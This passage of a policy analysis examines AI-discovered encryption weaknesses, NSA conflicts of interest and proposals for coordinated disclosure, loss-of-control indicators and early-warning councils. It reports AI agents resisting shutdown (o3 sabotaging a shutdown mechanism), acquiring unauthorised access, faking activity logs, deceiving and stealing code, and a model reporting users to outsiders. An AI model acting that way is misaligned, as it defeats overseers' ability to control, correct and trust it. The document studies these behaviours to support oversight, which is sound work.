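Suppose replacement takes four years and the organization uses the old encryption until the replacement is complete. A message sent in year t that must stay secret for S years is exposed if t + S is later than year B.

| Data must stay secret for | Exposed if the break comes in 8 years | Exposed if the break comes in 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5 years | Messages from the last year before replacement | Messages from the last 3 years before replacement |
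| 10 years | Everything sent during the 4 years | Everything sent during the 4 years |

A shop protecting this week's card payments faces little risk under either assumption, but an embassy whose cables must stay secret for a decade is already losing secrets to anyone who records them. Most of the national security systems that the NSA addressed are in the embassy's position, because they handle intelligence, weapons and classified data. The three agencies were also reassuring the general public, and their wording does not rule out an immediate danger to a few targets or a widespread danger later.

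The distinction is sound, but the agencies explained it badly. Readers had to reconcile two documents issued on the same day, and the person who wrote one had also signed the other. Grabo's complaint about officials who soften a warning to get every agency's agreement may apply here. Markets reacted to the conflicting messages, and on 5 December the administration and the companies coordinated a second round of statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an official who assured people that nobody was emptying their bank accounts and that they did not need to stockpile food. A single statement telling organizations to ask how long their data must stay secret would have avoided much of this.

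### A task without an explanation

The NSA did not tell defenders what was wrong, but it asked organizations to list where they use cryptography, update their internet connections and certificates, and put quantum-resistant requirements in new contracts. It said they should isolate and monitor any systems they could not fix at once, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

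The government could ask thousands of organizations to start switching to ML-KEM while very few people knew the details of the weakness, because the remedy does not depend on those details. The switch reveals nothing about what the AI models discovered, whereas a software patch can lead attackers to the flaw it repairs. The same approach would not have worked for the processor flaws of 2017.

Secrecy makes it harder to set priorities. A hospital that uses several older encryption methods cannot tell which is weakest, so it has to rank its systems by how long their data must stay secret and how hard they are to replace. It also cannot judge whether the warning justifies diverting money from other plans. Keenan Skelly, who runs a security company, said in gHale's article that the recommended algorithms were the same as before and that "What's new is the clock." The NSA had been urging organizations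 to start preparing since at least 2023. ITPro cites a report that only 27% of companies were on course to be ready in time, so general advice had evidently not persuaded most of them.

Other evidence made the warning more credible. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technical officer, told the Financial Times the discovery was new and valid. Cloudflare's chief executive said he had moved his company's deadline to 2027 "based on new information". Rushing such a project is expensive, which makes the decision more convincing than a signature on a statement of support.

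These confirmations are not fully independent. The NCSC learned of the discovery from an NSA briefing, and Cloudflare may have got its information from the government or the AI companies. The most valuable confirmation is that Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, although they have not said whether they found the same ones. It is also the most worrying, because a third developer could presumably find such weaknesses too.

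### An agency that breaks codes and protects them

Anthropic and OpenAI reported a weakness in encryption to the NSA, whose work includes breaking encryption to read foreign communications. A weakness that only the NSA and the two companies know about could help with that work. The agency also protects the government's most sensitive systems, which the same weakness could expose.

It has resolved this conflict both ways, sometimes within one project. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, the first US government standard for encrypting unclassified data. IBM's designers discovered a powerful attack and strengthened the cipher against it, but after talks with the NSA they kept the attack secret. Outsiders published it around 1990. The NSA had also persuaded IBM that a shorter key would be enough, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every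 possible key.

The NSA later did lasting damage to trust by promoting a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST adopted as a standard. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain of its constants could have kept a secret value that made its output predictable. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 indicated that the NSA had deliberately pushed the flawed design, and NIST withdrew its recommendation the following year. Freedom Bunker's *It's About Keeping It From You* (2026), an article on a political news site, mentions a Reuters report that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default in its products. RSA denied ever trying to weaken its products.

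In 2015 Representative Thomas Massie proposed barring NIST from spending money to consult the NSA or CIA on altering cryptographic standards. The House passed his amendment by 383 votes to 43, but the final bill left it out. In December 2026 Massie said AI would inevitably find secret government backdoors. A developer that found one would have to decide whether to report it to the agency that had put it there. The weaknesses found in 2026 do not seem to be backdoors, since the companies trace them to the mathematics itself.

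The NSA's public conduct in 2026 mostly favoured defence. It told everyone to stop using the affected methods, which will eventually reduce what the NSA itself can read. But foreign governments will also take years to switch, and the public cannot tell whether the NSA is using the weaknesses in the meantime. The NCSC's reassurance doesn't help much here, because the centre is part of GCHQ, the British agency that, like the NSA, both protects communications and intercepts them.

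The conflict is milder than the one in China's 48-hour rule, because the American companies reported voluntarily and CAISI, a civilian office, was also told. It still affects early warning, because a developer that suspects the NSA of wanting to leave a weakness unfixed may prefer to tell a standards body, another government or the public first.

### The voluntary review of academic papers

The NSA had sought voluntary restraint from cryptographers once before. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key cryptography, and academic research on codes grew quickly. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineering society that its conferences might violate arms export rules. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew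 the order after protests.

Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then proposed a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the agency's general counsel. In February 1981 the group recommended a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency would be able to ask for changes and a committee could advise on disputes, but authors would remain free to publish. Davida, a group member, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary and harmful to research.

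Keeping a paper unpublished required the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone who had received the paper for review passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

The NSA's 2026 request went further than the 1981 arrangement because it asked companies to stop or confine the research itself. Inman's review dealt with publication and left scientists free to do the research. A professor who refused in 1981 risked little, but a developer that refuses now has to consider what the same government did to Fable 5 and how it will treat the developer's next release. The 1981 group also worked in the open and published its recommendations, with Davida's dissent attached.

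The reasons for restraint are better now than they were then. Many of the academic papers described ways to protect information, and public research on those methods produced the encryption that online banking and shopping came to depend on. The 2026 findings are weaknesses in systems already in use, and the few companies that know about them can keep a secret more easily than a whole academic field could.

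### A pause or more research

VandeHei reports that officials fear China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. Constantin's *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (2026) adds that the Financial Times found Anthropic and OpenAI still vulnerable to state hackers. A mathematical method may fill only a few pages, which makes it easier to steal than the enormous file of a model's weights, but it cannot be stolen if nobody has worked it out. The gap between discovery and repair is also unusually wide, since a model might improve an attack in weeks while hospitals and banks need years to replace their equipment.

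A separate reason to give the NSA access first is that officials can begin with the systems whose loss would do the most harm. Another is that the NSA is, in VandeHei's view, the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test leading models and handle an encryption crisis. Confining the research to small teams would let some of it continue while limiting how many people could leak it.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on 4 December that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing legitimate research, because that would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day. Both companies clearly stand to benefit from her conclusion, though they also restricted access to the findings and began adding safeguards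 to stop their models from helping people attack widely used cryptography.

A pause would also leave the new standards less tested just as they come into use. In a July passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green wrote that there could not be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is choosing replacements for its old algorithms. The example of HAWK supports his point, because Anthropic's researchers weakened it while it was still a proposal, so no bank or army had to replace it. Researchers could pause work on the old methods and keep testing the new ones, but techniques developed for one may well help with the other.

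The choice depends mainly on how long rivals would need to make the discovery themselves. IBM and the NSA kept their method of attack from the public for about 16 years, and a lead that long would cover the whole migration. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests a much shorter lead. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leaders by four to seven months in hacking. If the gap were the same in mathematics, then sometime between January and April 2027 anyone could download a model comparable to one that a developer tested in September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI might not have finished moving their own systems by then, and federal agencies would have more than three and a half years to go.

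Users of a comparable model would still have to find the weakness and then pay for the computing to turn it into a working attack, which the American companies have apparently not done. Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so they might understand a weakness well before they could exploit it. That delay would give defenders extra warning time, but only if they had begun replacing the old encryption before learning what was wrong with it.

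## Proposals for a clearinghouse and for lists of warning signs

Anthropic and OpenAI took their encryption findings to the NSA and CAISI in private talks. A developer whose model had learned to design viruses might not know whom to tell. Executive Order 14409 created a Treasury-led clearinghouse, but according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, it coordinates the discovery and repair of software flaws. A clearinghouse for early warning would receive reports of what models can do and pass them to people who can respond. Researchers had proposed one in detail two years earlier.

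### How coordinated disclosure would work

In computer security, it is customary to report a flaw privately before publishing it. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, adapts this custom to AI. A dual-use capability is one that could seriously threaten security or public safety but may also help defenders.

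The process starts with a finder, who may work for the developer, a contracted tester such as METR, a government institute or a university. An outside finder tells both the developer and a coordinator, ideally a government office. The finder's report identifies the model, gives the results of its dangerous-capability tests and describes any safeguards. It leaves out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a rival could steal and use.

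The coordinator decides how urgent the report is and who should receive it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend copying CISA's method for software flaws, which produces an instruction such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act" instead of a score out of ten. The instruction depends on factors such as how easily someone could exploit the capability and how badly it could hurt the public. Officials would still have to agree on what a word like "high" means in numbers, because one may take it to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

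The report would then go to a working group for that kind of danger, led by an agency that already deals with it. CISA would lead on hacking, for example, and the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear weapons. No agency is clearly responsible for models that evade human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports itself. A threat to hundreds of lives or more would go to the President and the National Security Council. The working group would check the finding and bring in whoever could reduce the danger. The developer might restrict access to the model, or a cloud company might refuse to run it.

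One of the paper's two worked examples closely resembles the case of Mythos Preview. In the example, a developer discovers during training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the finding, and agencies use the model to find and repair flaws. When an adversary builds an equally capable model a year later, its attacks achieve little. In reality, CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after its launch, and open-weight models trail the leading models in hacking ability by four to seven months. Coordinated disclosure would have brought in the right agency sooner, but defenders would have had much less than the year the example assumes.

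### An office in the Commerce Department

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) turned the proposal into a memo for Congress. It proposes putting the coordinator in the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security and requiring developers to report test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike the later state laws, this requirement would produce a report before a capability had hurt anyone.

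The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. O'Brien and colleagues expect the most important ones to come from five to ten companies that test several abilities about once a quarter. If each company tests six abilities, they would send 120 to 240 reports a year. Fifteen people working 220 days a year could spend almost 14 person-days on each of 240 reports, but only about three on each of 1,000.

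Vague rules would increase the number of reports, because companies that fear being punished for not reporting will report everything. O'Brien and colleagues note that the American hotline for child abuse images has struggled to manage its reports. They suggest giving known testers an electronic signature that moves their reports to the front of the queue. Clear thresholds would also help, but they could be set too high. Several of the experts warned that a system designed to catch sudden jumps could miss a danger that builds up in small steps.

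The memo also considered other homes for the office. Events since 2024 have weakened the case for most of them.

| Possible home | Argument for it in 2024 | Developments by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Already received developers' reports; knew AI hardware from its work on export controls | Trump revoked the reporting order; the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 |
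| CAISI, then the US AI Safety Institute | Expertise in AI safety; not a regulator | Lost two directors in four months; three senior officials reportedly moving to the White House |
| CISA | Already ran a system for sharing cyber threats | Lost more than a third of its staff |
| Department of Energy | Classified laboratories and nuclear expertise | Received orders to build partnerships with AI companies |

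Kraprayoon and colleagues considered the bureau's experience with export controls an advantage. After the summer of 2026, a developer might see that experience as a reason to keep quiet. CAISI is in the same department, but it cannot punish anyone, and developers already give it their models. It is probably the better choice if Congress funds the extra work and limits what the export-control staff can do with an unconfirmed report.

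Developers also hesitate to share test results with one another, partly because they are unsure whether competition law allows it. The memo suggests a safe harbour for safety information, which Congress could write into law or the Federal Trade Commission could grant by promising not to take action against such sharing. The protection could be narrow, covering two developers who tell each other that their models can carry out a certain kind of attack. An agreement to delay both releases would restrict competition and should need separate approval. Having each company report to a government office instead of to its rivals would mostly avoid the problem.

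A central store of dangerous findings would attract spies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s Defenders Need an AI Fast Lane* raises the same concern about giving agencies early access to models, since a thief could target both the models and what officials discover with them. Leaving training methods out of the reports limits what a thief could learn, but someone who learned only that a certain attack works would still know what to look for.

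Findings are not safe inside companies either. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports that prosecutors alleged in October that an OpenAI engineer had hidden a recording device in an office where staff held confidential meetings, some about dealings with governments. The coordinator could reduce the risk by keeping only short summaries and leaving the details with the developer and the relevant working group.

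### A biological finding

The second example in O'Brien and colleagues' paper concerns a tool for designing biological molecules. With each new version, a larger share of the viruses it designs seem likely to work. Before the latest release, academic researchers adapt the tool and find that it could help someone design a more transmissible virus. Some of its designs also look unlike any known pathogen, which is a serious problem because companies that make DNA to order mostly screen for sequences that resemble known dangerous ones.

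The researchers report the finding to the developer, which reports it to the coordinator. If the developer does not, the researchers can go to the coordinator directly. The coordinator sends the finding to a working group under the Defense Department or the Department of Health and Human Services, and a military laboratory tests it by experiment. Officials then ask the developer to restrict the tool to scientists with a legitimate need. They also help DNA companies develop screening that does not rely on resemblance, and explore whether the tool could speed up vaccine design.

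The memo's rule would probably not require this report. Biological design tools are usually much smaller than general-purpose models, which is why Biden's order gave them a separate threshold of 10²³ operations. The memo mentions only 10²⁶, so the warning would depend on volunteers, who might hesitate because the experiment that proves a dangerous ability can be illegal. Restricting access also works only while the developer controls every copy. The paper's summary describes the tool as open-source, and nobody can take back copies already downloaded.

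The paper supposes that many others could build a similar tool within six to twelve months. The first Covid-19 vaccine was authorized in the United States eleven months after the virus's genome was published. That was exceptionally fast, and its makers knew which virus they were fighting. Better screening of DNA orders is a more realistic goal in that time than a new vaccine.

### Seven signs of losing control

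Coordinated disclosure deals mainly with what people could do with a model. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has drawn up a list for a different danger, that people will lose control of the model itself. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrowed the intelligence analysts' distinction between an indicator and an indication. They chose seven indicators:

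- **Scheming:** a system secretly pursues its own goal while appearing to obey.
- **Manipulation:** it exploits vulnerable people, or works with other AI systems to get round human control.
- **Deception:** it systematically gives people false beliefs, by lying or by leaving out important facts.
- **Self-preserving behaviour:** it resists shutdown, correction or replacement. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials.
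- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** it obtains data, permissions or human help that nobody allowed it to have.
- **Goal misgeneralization:** it competently pursues the wrong goal. In one game, an agent that had apparently learned to collect a coin kept running to the right-hand end after researchers moved the coin elsewhere.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** its good behaviour gradually deteriorates while it is in use.

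Six warning levels, numbered 0 to 5, summarize how serious the indications are.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system; growing frequency or sophistication |
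| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; behaviour that undermines safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

On 6 August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2. It covered the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AISI incident and a set of incidents Anthropic found when it checked 141,006 of its test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models reached the real systems of three organizations because someone had left internet access on by mistake. In one case Mythos 5 published a software package that ran on 15 outsiders' computers within about an hour.

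| Incident | Indicators the institute identified | Highest level with a matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test runs | Unauthorized resource acquisition | 3, if the three intrusions form a pattern |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Unauthorized resource acquisition, goal misgeneralization | 3 on 6 August; 4 by the end of the month |
| UK AISI incident | Unauthorized resource acquisition, deception, manipulation | 4 |

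The institute's own findings support a higher rating than the one it gave, because it identified three indicators in the UK AISI case, which is a criterion for Level 4. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list most of the Level 4 criteria in one sentence, separated by semicolons, without making clear whether a case must meet one or all of them. If all are required, this case does not qualify for Level 4, because nobody found any resulting harm.

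Evidence that arrived after 6 August strengthened the case for putting the Hugging Face attack at Level 4. The agents' faked activity logs look like strategic concealment, and the theft of private code was a measurable harm. A sceptic could reply that all these agents were being tested with safeguards switched off, and that six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. These points would support Level 2, or even Level 1 if anything that begins in a test counts as research.

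The levels are hard to apply because a single number covers where the behaviour occurred, how common it is, what form it took and how much damage it did. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the testing group Apollo Research, instead grade loss of control by its severity and persistence. An attack that defenders stopped within days would rank low on that scale, however many indicators it showed. A government could publish both kinds of rating, since behaviour can become more alarming before it does much damage.

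The Level 2 criteria had also been met by February, when Tkeshelashvili and colleagues reported that all seven indicators had appeared, including in products in use. They declined to say what the current level was. If it was 2, it stayed there when AI agents broke into real companies five months later, so an official who watched only the level would not have learned of the break-ins.

A rating becomes more useful when it triggers an agreed step. The institute found that in every incident, developers or testers had disabled some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had a route to the internet. A government could agree with developers that, at Level 2, hacking tests run only with live monitoring. This would be a small enough burden to justify even if the rating turned out to be too high.

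### A testing office, allies and a weekly council

In November 2025, Egan, Michaels and Withers proposed a broader plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They want the government to notice new AI abilities, change policy quickly and contain incidents. CAISI would lead the government's work on AI risks and receive $59.2 million a year, about six times what Congress gave it for 2026. A working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council would prepare responses in advance and report regularly to Congress.

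The plan relies on voluntary reports at first, but Egan and colleagues explain why developers may stop providing them. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' misconduct to outsiders. Later tests found similar behaviour in other companies' models, so disclosure had made Anthropic look worse than companies that had said nothing. Lawyers reportedly advised another developer not to help the government assess chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because doing so might expose it to liability or regulation. Egan and colleagues therefore want stronger protection for whistleblowers and a plan for compulsory reporting and testing that officials could use if the voluntary system fails.

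That reserve plan would also make it harder for the largest developers to capture the testing office. If CAISI depends on their goodwill for access, it has a reason to soften its findings. Semafor's *View* notes that the White House discussed its secret testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models it would cover. Publishing the criteria and using testers the developers did not choose would give outsiders some way to detect favouritism. The government also needs staff who can challenge what companies tell them. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called in October for an immediate effort to rebuild that expertise.

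*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, a 2024 Hoover Institution paper by Philip Zelikow, who directed the staff of the 9/11 Commission, and three colleagues, proposed that the United States and close allies work together to assess what hostile users could do with the most capable models and to prepare defences. If two countries test a model separately, each can catch the other's mistakes, but every extra partner adds a risk of leaks. The allies would also need a written agreement on how early each partner gets a model, given the dispute over UK AISI's access.

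In August 2026, Jen Easterly proposed a council that would meet every week and include technical leaders from the frontier developers and senior intelligence officials. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), the version of her proposal in the Oman Observer, has no byline, but its author mentions leading CISA from 2021 to 2025, as Easterly did. The council would examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of Chinese and open-weight models, and look for the most dangerous plausible explanation. Each week it would send one senior White House official a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. That official could order more tests, convene an emergency response or alert the President.

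Easterly says that none of this requires a new agency or law. Her plan names the person who must receive the warning and decide what to do, which warning systems often fail to do. The plan would also have had time to work before the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI staff saw the first warning sign 46 days before the break-in, long enough for six weekly meetings. But OpenAI's representative could have raised the matter only if those staff had passed it on. Developers would also decide which near misses to mention in front of their rivals. Government testers and whistleblowers should therefore be able to put items on the agenda.

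Weekly worst-case assessments could also tire the official who reads them. If a capability jump has a 10% chance of occurring in any quarter, the council would see an average of 0.4 jumps a year and write 52 assessments, or 130 for each jump. The official would soon stop expecting one. Assessments would be easier to take seriously if they included a probability and a list of what had changed since the previous week.

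The administration's Super Intelligence Force, under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, could take on this work. It first met at the White House on 15 October, and Frudd reports that Clayton described the meeting as building on September's voluntary accord. To match Easterly's proposal, the group would have to meet weekly with the developers' technical staff and answer to one official with the power to act.

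### Preparing without a forecast

All these proposals depend on someone recognizing the danger in time. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that future systems may escape control in ways nobody has listed, and faster than people can respond. One answer is to spend less on predicting AI and more on abilities that would help in almost any crisis, such as backup communications, spare hospital capacity and teams that can repair software quickly. Defence planners call this capability-based planning, where "capability" means what the government can do, not what a model can do. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* takes a similar approach to AI, recommending comprehensive emergency protocols.

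General preparation can make up for a late warning. In the opening example, the developer had to report by day 10 to leave 20 days for a decision and 150 for repairs. If rehearsed plans cut the decision to five days and earlier work on the networks cut the repairs to 110, the latest useful report would move to day 65, and a developer that reported on day 60 would be in time.

Preparation may also prevent an overreaction. Lawfare reports that some officials, caught unprepared by Mythos Preview, floated highly restrictive pre-release licensing. Officials who already have a set of tested, smaller measures have less reason to propose such a restrictive one.

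Even a well-prepared government needs to know when to activate its plans and which ones to use. Disconnecting a power company's computers from the internet would help against an AI-driven hacking campaign but not against a disease outbreak. The government also needs to know what to stockpile, since no country can afford enough vaccines, equipment and spare machinery for every possible disaster. Rosen and Covino urged officials in *After Mythos* (May 2026) to look beyond hacking because they expected other dangers, including biological ones, to emerge. Officials could use such broad advice to justify buying protective equipment, but not to decide which vaccine to develop.

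Lawfare suggests that a few weeks' notice might have been enough for defenders against Mythos Preview, though this seems optimistic for industrial equipment. It also suggests that biological defences take much longer. If others could copy the virus-design tool within 180 days, and a vaccine took 335 days, as the first Covid-19 vaccine did, work on the vaccine would have to begin 155 days before anyone discovered what the tool could do. The developer would have no discovery to report at that point, so officials would have to act on a forecast based on the rising share of workable designs from earlier versions.
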